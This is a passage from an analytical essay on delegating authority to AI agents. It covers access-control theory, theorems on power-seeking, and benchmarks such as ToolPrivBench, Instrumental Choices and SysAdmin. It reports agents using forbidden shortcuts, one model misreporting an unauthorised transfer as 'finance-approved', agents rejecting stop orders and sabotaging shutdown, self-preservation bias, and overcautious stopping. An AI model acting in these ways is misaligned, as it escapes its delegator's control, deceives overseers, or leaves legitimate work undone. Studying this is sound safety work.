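The agent can act alone in the first arrangement but needs the helper's cooperation in the second. Snyder calls it theft when a party obtains a right that none of the original holders granted, and gives a separate test for this. He also shows how to calculate the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to spread, which is one in the first arrangement and two in the second. A delegator may therefore accept the second arrangement if it trusts the helper. That trust is harder to justify if the helper is an AI agent that acts on text from outside the firm, since someone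 might trick it into carrying out the two steps.

### Access tokens and AI agents

An AI agent often receives many permissions at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. If the user signs in with a common type of access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to that user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would cover that task, but the next task might be to fix a bug, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository.

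Parkinson and colleagues distinguish a permission, an authorised operation on a resource, from effective authority. Effective authority covers every operation the agent can cause the system to perform, directly or through credentials and tools within its reach. The agent in the first arrangement above had no permission to make payments, but its effective authority included payments once the helper could make them.

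Some combinations of tools are dangerous even if no right passes from one party to another. Parkinson and colleagues build on a rule that an agent should not have all three of these in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. An assistant with all three might read an instruction a stranger posted, follow it, and publish private code. Forty tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, too many to review by hand. It is easier to label each tool with the properties it has and check whether the labels in a session include all three, but this works only if the labels are correct.

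The delegator also does not know which tools the agent will choose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that users typically specify a goal and the agent chooses its operations as it gathers information. The agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, and two routes to the same goal may require different rights.

If the agent can also write and run programs, the question is again undecidable. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires knowing whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program and input. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but it is again PSPACE-complete. They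 also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, much as the agent and its supervising helper were.

The paper's title overstates what these results imply for any one delegator. They rule out a checker that is right about every agent, but not one that refuses whatever it cannot prove safe. Such a checker would also refuse some harmless work. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), no finite set of checkable rules can admit every safe plan and no unsafe one. Its example is a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe. If the puzzle has no solution, the plan is harmless because the safe is never opened, but a checker may be unable to prove that. A cautious checker might refuse very little from an invoicing agent that has five fixed tools and cannot run code.

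Prediction is easier when the rules only allow rights to narrow. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent that delegates work can pass on all or part of its authority but can never add to it, so the original grant is an upper limit for every later agent. *DelegateGuard* also proves that narrowing cannot stop every kind of misuse without controls on content. For example, an agent allowed to read a contract and email a client could still send the client the wrong page.

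### What a list of permissions leaves out

Even a perfect test of rights misses some of the trustee's options, such as sharing information. In the access matrix, Joe could not pass on his right to read Data, but he could copy its contents into a new file of his own and let anyone read that. If Sam later withdrew Joe's right, the copy would remain. Bishop therefore uses a second set of rules to trace how information can move without any change in rights. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal likewise treats a session as having had access to sensitive data even after that access ends.

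Copies of the agent raise a similar problem. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that started it changes its plan. The firm's access matrix has no row for a copy that runs on a computer outside the firm.

The matrix might show that an agent may spend $500 a month, but not what it could buy. The agent could rent a server or pay a freelancer, and the firm would have no record of the rights that came with either purchase. The matrix also leaves out skill. If the firm replaces the model behind its agent with a more capable one, the matrix stays the same, but the agent may be able to do new things with the same rights.

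Other people and systems may also come to depend on the agent. Suppose customers' ordering systems send requests directly to the invoicing agent, and a clerk approves whatever payments it recommends. The agent can then get payments made without the right to make them. The firm still has the right to switch the agent off, but may hesitate because doing so would stop the firm's billing.

### Three ways in which options grow

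An agent can gain an option when the delegator grants it, when several grants combine to create it, or when the agent takes it without any grant.

| Source of the new option | Example | What the delegator can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator grants it | The firm lets the agent issue refunds | Which rights it is giving, if it reads the grant |
| Several grants combine | The agent takes the right to pay from a helper | Whether this can happen, if the rules are simple and the record is complete |
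| The agent takes it without a grant | The agent guesses a password | Only a rough estimate |

Growth through grants is the easiest to predict, but delegators often pay little attention to it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one software vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and another vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but if users approve almost everything, an agent's rights can grow quickly through decisions that each seem minor.

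Predicting what a delegate could do by combining its powers depends on having a complete record of those powers. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a system that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued. If a tool has kept an old password, a test that omits the password may wrongly indicate that the arrangement is safe.

The options an agent takes for itself matter most to the loyalty condition, because they may make possible the abuse that would benefit the agent most, as the hidden account did in the earlier worked example. A delegator that looks only at the rights it has granted will underestimate how much the agent could gain from that abuse.

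Better records can make some of these cases predictable. When the invoicing agent finds a password in an old message, it gains an option that nobody granted. But a password works for anyone who knows it, so the firm could record the message as an object with a right to the payments system, and anyone who can read the message can take that right. The firm could then use the take-grant test to find this route before the agent used it, but only if it knew that the message contained a password.

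## Why would a trustee want options its task does not require?

A firm can know every route by which its agent could gain access without knowing whether the agent would use one. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the task requires. The usual argument for why an agent might do this is that extra options are useful for almost any goal. An agent that does not value power for its own sake, such as one that only wants to send invoices, could therefore still have a reason to acquire them.

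### What extra options are worth

Suppose an agent chooses between a position that leads to a single outcome and one that lets it pick any of three others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat the value of each outcome to the agent as an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows the values and wants the best of the four outcomes. That outcome is among the three with probability 3/4, so the agent chooses the position with more options with the same probability. On average, the best of the three outcomes is worth 3/4 to the agent, and the single outcome is worth 1/2.

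Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a longer game of this kind. Each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. The first prize has an even chance of being better than any single later prize, but the agent takes it at once only if it is better than all of them. With ten prizes of independent random value, the chance of that is one in ten.

The value that each additional option adds falls quickly. The best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so a second outcome adds 1/6 and a tenth adds only 1/110. Extra outcomes are also useful only if they differ in ways that matter to the agent. If the three outcomes always had equal value, the agent would prefer them only half the time. An invoicing agent, for example, would gain nothing from access to fifty folders of old newsletters.

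### POWER and shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which is like a stochastic game with one player. The agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each. The reward function, which is the agent's goal, gives the reward for every state. An optimal policy is a rule of behaviour that earns as much discounted reward as possible.

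The POWER of a state measures how well an agent could achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here δ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the total discounted reward from s onward if the agent acts optimally. The average is over reward functions, each weighted by how likely the observer thinks it is. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor (1 − δ)/δ turns the total into an amount per period, so it does not grow without limit as δ approaches 1.

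Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. The agent receives the same reward R in every period, so V is R/(1 − δ) and the formula reduces to R. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, and with three such states it has 3/4, as in the opening example. Shutdown has low POWER because the agent cannot move to another state, even though the reward in shutdown is no lower on average than in any other state.

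Judged by POWER, an agent has much less reason to resist a brief interruption than permanent revocation of its access. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − δ. With δ at 0.9, a firm that suspended its agent for one period and always restored its access in the next would lower the agent's POWER by no more than 0.1.

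POWER depends on the observer's beliefs about the agent's goal. If the observer were certain that the agent received a reward only when shut down, shutdown would have the highest POWER. The main theorems therefore count goals in a way that does not depend on one set of beliefs. For example, if there are four final states, one of which is shutdown, four different rewards can be assigned to them in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the other three states gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family of rearrangements, it holds at least as often as its opposite.

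The proof needs a symmetry in the environment, meaning that under some relabelling of the states, the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set of options better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that makes the larger set better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the larger set is better under at least as many reward functions as the smaller set is.

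Exact copies are rare because the paths to the states must match as well. But an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward is indifferent to the path, so only the places where it could end up need to match. Turner and colleagues show that, for any given resting place, most reward functions lead this agent to end up elsewhere if it has at least two others to choose from. The agent could pass through an ordinary resting place on its way to another, but it cannot leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown completely. In their Pac-Man example, the player who goes left will meet a ghost and die, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions favour another direction, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

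The theorems cover optimal agents in finite environments they can fully observe. Even there, gaining POWER can be suboptimal for most goals, because POWER averages over goals and a large gain for a few can outweigh small losses for many. The model also has no delegator. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it from others.

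### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events. He does not assume that the agent collects rewards over time, and it may rank the final outcomes in any way. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. From each position in the tree, it can bring about a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, and it has more power when that set is larger.

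Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function in advance and gives complete indifference zero probability. He compares four ways one position can be stronger than another.

| Notion of power | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position and at least one more | The stronger position more often |
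| Interiority | Lotteries beyond the weaker position's in every direction | The stronger position with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after some relabelling of outcomes | The stronger position at least as often |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after some relabelling of outcomes | The stronger position more often |

Survival is roughly a case of inclusion, since an agent that survives can usually produce the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing. So is free information, which the agent can ignore. Money comes closer to interiority because it can help with almost any goal, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Every random agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain a position that is stronger in the sense of interiority, but some would accept no risk for one that is stronger only by inclusion.

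Real choices rarely fit inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off something that another would have left open. The permuted versions cover more cases but still leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares a position that lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, with a position that lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Suppose the outcomes are four suppliers, one of which will get a contract. An agent that dislikes one supplier and is equally happy with the other three does best to rule that one out, because it is then certain to be satisfied. Favouring an acceptable supplier would satisfy it with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one supplier does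 better to favour it, which satisfies the agent with probability 1/2, than to rule out another, which does so with probability 1/3. Predicting which position an agent will want therefore requires knowing how easily it is satisfied.

An agent's choices are easier to predict when it could gain something close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than absolute power, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent would pass up the chance only if its prospects were already very good or if trying would set back its goals a great deal. Tarsney thinks the general argument may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can expect anything close to absolute power.

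One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when two parties want different things and neither will defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the other cannot prevent it. A firm loses little power if its agent can also read the product catalogue, but it does lose power if the agent can keep its account open against the firm's wishes.

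### How the argument changes during a delegation

Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues model a delegator who can revoke the delegation. Their results still suggest that the argument for power-seeking is weakest when a delegation begins and gets stronger as the delegator becomes less able to revoke it.

At first, the invoicing agent must choose between looking for a password and leaving things as they are. Looking takes time and may lose it the account it already has, so neither choice leaves open everything that the other does. Once the firm can no longer close the account, the agent can look for the password and keep everything it had before, so the options it gets by looking come close to including all those it would have otherwise. If it could also approve payments, alter the records and block new administrators, it would have nearly absolute power over the firm's billing, though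 not over anything else.

Suppose that the agent in the opening example can either keep its single outcome or try to reach a position with n others. If it tries, the delegator stops it with probability c, and the agent gets nothing. With values drawn at random as before, trying is the better choice for a fraction (1 − c) × n/(n + 1) of possible goals.

| Chance that the delegator stops the attempt | Share of goals that favour trying, 3 outcomes | Share of goals that favour trying, 99 outcomes |
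|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 75% | 99% |

Few agents would make the attempt, even for a very large prize, when the delegator can stop nine attempts in ten, but the attempt is worthwhile under most goals when the delegator can stop only one in ten. These percentages come from the invented distribution. An agent that was already nearly satisfied would gain less from trying.

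### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind move too quickly from what would help a goal to what an agent will do. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
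- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He had already distinguished the claim that something is useful for an agent's goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about usefulness needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

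Gallow's version of the objection is that gaining and having more options can have drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Having more options can also make choosing take longer and may cause resentment. In the opening example, 75 per cent of goals favour reaching the three outcomes. If reaching them subtracts 0.25 from their value to the agent, that share falls to about 50 per cent, and if it subtracts 0.5, the share falls to about 27 per cent.

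Some people reply that a very intelligent agent could acquire power with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. In a delegation, though, the downside depends partly on the delegator. If the firm loses the ability to close accounts, taking a password becomes less risky for any agent that would mind losing its account.

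Thorstad mainly argues against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but much less extreme behaviour can put a delegator at risk, because even a small net gain from abuse breaks the loyalty condition. Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. An agent with similarly moderate ambitions might keep a spare login, then copy some records, then make itself hard to replace, which together could leave the firm unable to revoke the delegation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may also care somewhat about the people who live there. Even so, those people may be unable to remove the more powerful state's government.

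The bank robbery example also applies to small abuses. An agent that cares about staying within its permissions may leave a password alone even if it would lose nothing and risk nothing by using it. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have such scruples, nobody can be certain that one will choose more power. But he suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to be averse to power than attracted to it.

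#### Are an agent's goals anything like random?

A firm has some idea of what its agent values, because somebody trained the agent for a purpose. Thorstad argues that counting rearranged reward functions reveals little about what a particular agent will do, because the agent acts on the values it has. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two acts would describe a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

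Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that their theorems describe what to expect without prior information and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing their settings can direct them towards different goals. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it. This answers the complaint that real agents are not optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because it still counts settings without showing which ones training is likely to produce.

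Training could make a trustee more or less likely to want such options. Thorstad expects a capable system with reasonably good training data to learn that disempowering people is wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. Turner makes the general point in his thesis that a system may know what people want and still not do it. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act with a working password and an unfinished task. Turner also imagines training that favours staying alive and gaining resources because agents that did so completed more tasks. He offers this as an illustration and does not expect events to follow it in detail.

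Thorstad's Dreamland example raises a different problem for the counting argument. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead give little weight to the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much alike, then the fact that shutdown is only one state should matter little too. The objection works against counting states as they happen to appear in a model, but it is weaker when an agent's new options really differ for its purposes, as a payments login differs from a folder of newsletters.

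#### More choices are not always more power

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. But this bias need not make the agent protect itself. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so, other things being equal, an agent that picks a plan at the start and keeps to it is much more likely to play.

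Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and the two biases can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, he wrote that he did not know which bias would be stronger in a case a commenter raised. A third bias, towards preserving one's present desires, would matter to a firm that wants to retrain its agent. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the related claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

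Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Tarsney answers that when the possible loss is extreme, even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking would be more than enough to worry about. In an ordinary delegation, a lower chance can be enough, as in the earlier worked example, where a 24 per cent chance of disloyalty made delegation a bad bet when revocation was impossible.

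### When the permitted route is blocked

An agent can have a reason to gain more access even if its goal is modest. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring technology or hoarding resources would only slow it down, provided the shop is open and the agent can get in. If the door is locked, a key would help it get the milk.

The same thing can happen to the invoicing agent. Suppose the billing system accepts 90 per cent of its invoices, and an administrator's login would let it push through half of the rest. Before the agent sends an invoice, the login raises the chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent. Searching for the login would be worthwhile only if the drawbacks of the search amounted to less than a twentieth of what getting an invoice through is worth to the agent. Once the system has rejected an invoice, the login raises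 the chance from zero to 50 per cent, so it is worth ten times as much. An agent might therefore ignore a password for months while everything works, then use it the first time something fails.

To reason this way, the agent only needs to give more weight to finishing the task than to staying within its permissions. It does not need to care about survival or plan beyond the current invoice. An agent with the opposite priorities would report the rejection and wait, but training that rewarded only completed invoices would have given it little reason to learn to do so.

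If the agent can send the invoice only by using the login, doing so may not count as power-seeking, because the task requires it. But it still enlarges the agent's option set, because the login can do much more than send one invoice and keeps working after the invoice is sent.

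## Do AI agents take more access than their task needs?

An invoicing agent might use an administrator's login to push through a rejected invoice. If the firm gave it the login, the agent is using more of its granted authority than the task needs. If the agent found the login itself, it has gained an option that nobody gave it. Researchers have tested these two behaviours separately. Many agents choose a more powerful tool than they need, especially after a weaker one fails. Far fewer break a rule to gain new access while the permitted route is open, but the share rises steeply when that route is blocked. Outside these tests, agents have got into systems that nobody meant them to reach, and their operators took from twelve minutes to more than a week to find out.

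### Using more of what the delegator granted

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents make over-privileged choices, which means using a more powerful tool or permission when a weaker one would do. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. The agent can complete each task with any of six tools, three of which are standard and three of which carry more authority than the task requires. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent can use the ordinary personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the company database and skip the checks.

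At first, the standard tools return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has up to five turns to retry the tool, try another, move to a more powerful one or stop. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every standard one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and below 10 per cent for three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 usually turned to a powerful tool only after standard tools had failed, as in the example of the rejected invoice. It went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

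In 91 of the tasks, the powerful tools make a permanent or long-lasting change where a temporary one would do. GPT-5.2 chose such a tool in 16.5 per cent of these tasks (about 15) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.6 per cent (about 6). These counts are small, but the rates were each model's highest among the benchmark's five kinds of risk. A delegator should probably worry more about these choices than about an agent that reads an unnecessary file, since closing the agent's account does not undo the changes.

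Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. The first model's score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 67.4 to 10.5 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. The second model also became much less harmful by the usual measure, yet its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. ToolPrivBench contains no harmful requests, so training a model only to refuse them does not teach it to choose tools differently. Training aimed directly at tool choice did more, lowering Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27 per cent.

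#### Do agents know which tools are powerful?

An agent might choose a powerful tool only because it fails to recognise how powerful the tool is. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this by running all 544 tasks on eight models under five conditions (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). The first condition gave the agent no help. In the second, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In the third, the researchers told the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. The fourth combined the label and the instruction. The fifth added an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time.

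The privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices most on Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger Alibaba model, where the rate fell by 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent. The response-time labels did not significantly reduce the rate on any model and significantly raised it on two, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

Most of this 19.3-point improvement, however, came from the model delaying its use of powerful tools rather than avoiding them. ToolPrivBench stops counting the use of a powerful tool against the agent once it has tried every standard tool, even though each standard tool would work on a second call. With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B more often tried all three standard tools once and then used a powerful one, and such cases rose by 15.1 points. The labels worked better when combined with the instruction. The model then finished 51.1 per cent of tasks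 without any powerful tool, up from 18.8 per cent with neither.

The original measure can therefore miss many uses of powerful tools. With no help, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice by the benchmark's definition in 18.0 per cent of tasks, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 per cent.

Caution can have drawbacks too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9 per cent of tasks but completed only 19.9 per cent of tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. A firm that needs its invoices sent may well prefer a model that completes more tasks, and so end up with one that escalates.

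None of these choices enlarges the agent's option set, because the set included the powerful tools from the start. But a firm takes a risk when it grants broad permissions on the assumption that most of them will go unused.

### Acquiring what nobody granted

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown when the rules forbid them. Each of its seven tasks takes place on a simulated computer system and has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include submitting a job from an account with higher privileges than the agent's own and interfering with the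 controls that are about to shut down its machine.

Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the system for signs of the shortcut, so nearly all the results were independent of what the agent said about itself. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, or 66.3 per cent. The other eight models took it in 2.2 per cent of their runs, and two of those eight, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it.

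The versions differ widely, which the average does not show. The first and last counts in the table below come from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from the differences and the total they report.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
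| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes described in existential terms | 3 | 1.4% |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

In 18 of the 86 cases, the policy allowed what the agent did. Where the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut about 2 per cent of the time, and telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. In the two permitted versions, agents almost never took a shortcut that would not have helped. This supports the idea that agents seek access as a means to finish a task, at least in these seven settings.

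Even when the route was blocked, agents avoided the shortcut in more than 80% of runs. When GPT-5.5 was 500 credits short, it reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. In the same position, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, took the credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 records and confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at completing the task. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of these, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limits, though this does not prove that it understood them. Some agents then described their actions wrongly. One Gemini model called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", so a delegator who read only the final report would have had no reason to investigate.

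In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Two small changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: adding a reminder of the policy, and giving the agent an official way to report that it was stuck. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain.

#### Agents in charge of a computer

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models a Linux computer to administer. Each model worked through ten tasks, such as configuring a service or creating a user, in a single conversation. The models repeated this sequence under different conditions, completing 2,800 tasks in total. Another language model judged whether each had gone beyond its task by securing its own access, gathering resources, changing the system or hiding what it did.

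The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ran from zero for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the other 2,749 tasks, although the reviewers checked only a sample. Azarm and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's rate to hallucination, though a firm would still have to deal with the resulting changes. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes began one before it was assigned, guessing from the name what was wanted.

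Agents were more likely to take access they didn't need when a task took more turns. The rate was 1.0 per cent in tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 per cent in those that took 16 to 20, but the relationship was weak overall and clear in only some models. A threat to terminate the model for poor results did not raise the rate, which was 1 per cent with the threat alone and 2 per cent without it.

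The most worrying result in *SysAdmin* for a delegator may be one that Azarm and colleagues left out of the power-seeking score. During a run, they sent the model a security alert with an agreed code, ordering it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The alert reached Opus as a user message, because the researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, and Opus reasoned that it probably came from an attacker who had stolen the code. Some suspicion is sensible, because anyone could sabotage an agent that obeyed every order to stop. But a firm that plans to revoke its agent's authority by writing to it may have a much lower r than it believes, and closing the account or cutting the power would work better.

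#### Does training make agents worse?

Critics of the theorems on power-seeking ask which goals training actually produces. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied this in one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers publish versions from different stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

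At 16 points during training, the model answered the same 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown or copying itself, and a second model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of that kind. The share of answers that did was 25.0 per cent after imitation training and 38.2 per cent after preference training. It peaked at 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

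More reinforcement learning did not steadily make this model's written answers more power-seeking. The evidence is thin, because a single answer moves the rate by 1.3 points and the model only wrote about what it would do. When a second judge scored the answers, the two judges agreed on 88 per cent of them at the end of training but on 55 per cent at the peak. The fall from the first stage to the last is therefore better supported than the height of the peak. The paper gives two p-values for that fall, 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the text, though both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

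### Why the rates cannot be compared

Comparing these percentages doesn't show how power-seeking AI agents are in general, as the results for one model illustrate. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a slightly better AI system should replace an existing one. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as its replacement, with the same performance figures. Most models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40 per cent of cases. The table compares the result for a chat version of GPT-5.2 with that model's results in other tests.

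| Test | What counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolPrivBench, original run | Using a powerful tool while a standard one is untried | 9.7% |
| ToolPrivBench, October run | The same | 5.7% |
| ToolPrivBench, October run | Using a powerful tool at any point | 16.0% |
| *SysAdmin* | Going beyond the task in ways judged to be power-seeking | 1.5% |
| Migliarini and colleagues' test | Favouring itself in both roles | 61.3% |

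The last figure comes from written arguments in an assigned role, and the others come from simulated actions. The tests also give agents different opportunities. Every standard tool fails once in ToolPrivBench, while seven of the eight versions in *Instrumental Choices* leave the official route open. Azarm and colleagues tuned their judges not to flag unneeded use of administrator rights where that was standard practice, but ToolPrivBench is designed to catch something close to this, so the same behavior could be flagged in one test and not in the other.

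Results can differ even on the same test. Yang and colleagues reported a rate of 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Parkinson and colleagues got 12.9 per cent on the same tasks, partly because their copy of the model rarely escalated after an error and often called tools that did not exist.

#### Evaluation awareness and unclear instructions

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work, which would make the measured rate too low. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and the model avoided the shortcut in 10 of those. In the other, a Gemini model wrote that it might be in an exercise designed to tempt it, then took the shortcut anyway. The search could detect only suspicions that a model put into words. The measured rate could also be too high, because a model that treats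 a scenario as fiction may play the rogue machine that seems to fit the story. Nobody can adjust the figures without knowing which effect is larger.

AI agents usually overstep more often when their instructions are unclear. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a vague policy raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9 to 6.7 per cent. They also cite earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while doing simple mathematical work. A later analysis traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

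Anyone testing whether models value survival should discard cases that a misunderstanding could explain. But a firm estimating how often its agent will end up with access it shouldn't have should keep those cases, because its own instructions are probably unclear too.

### A research assistant in a university laboratory

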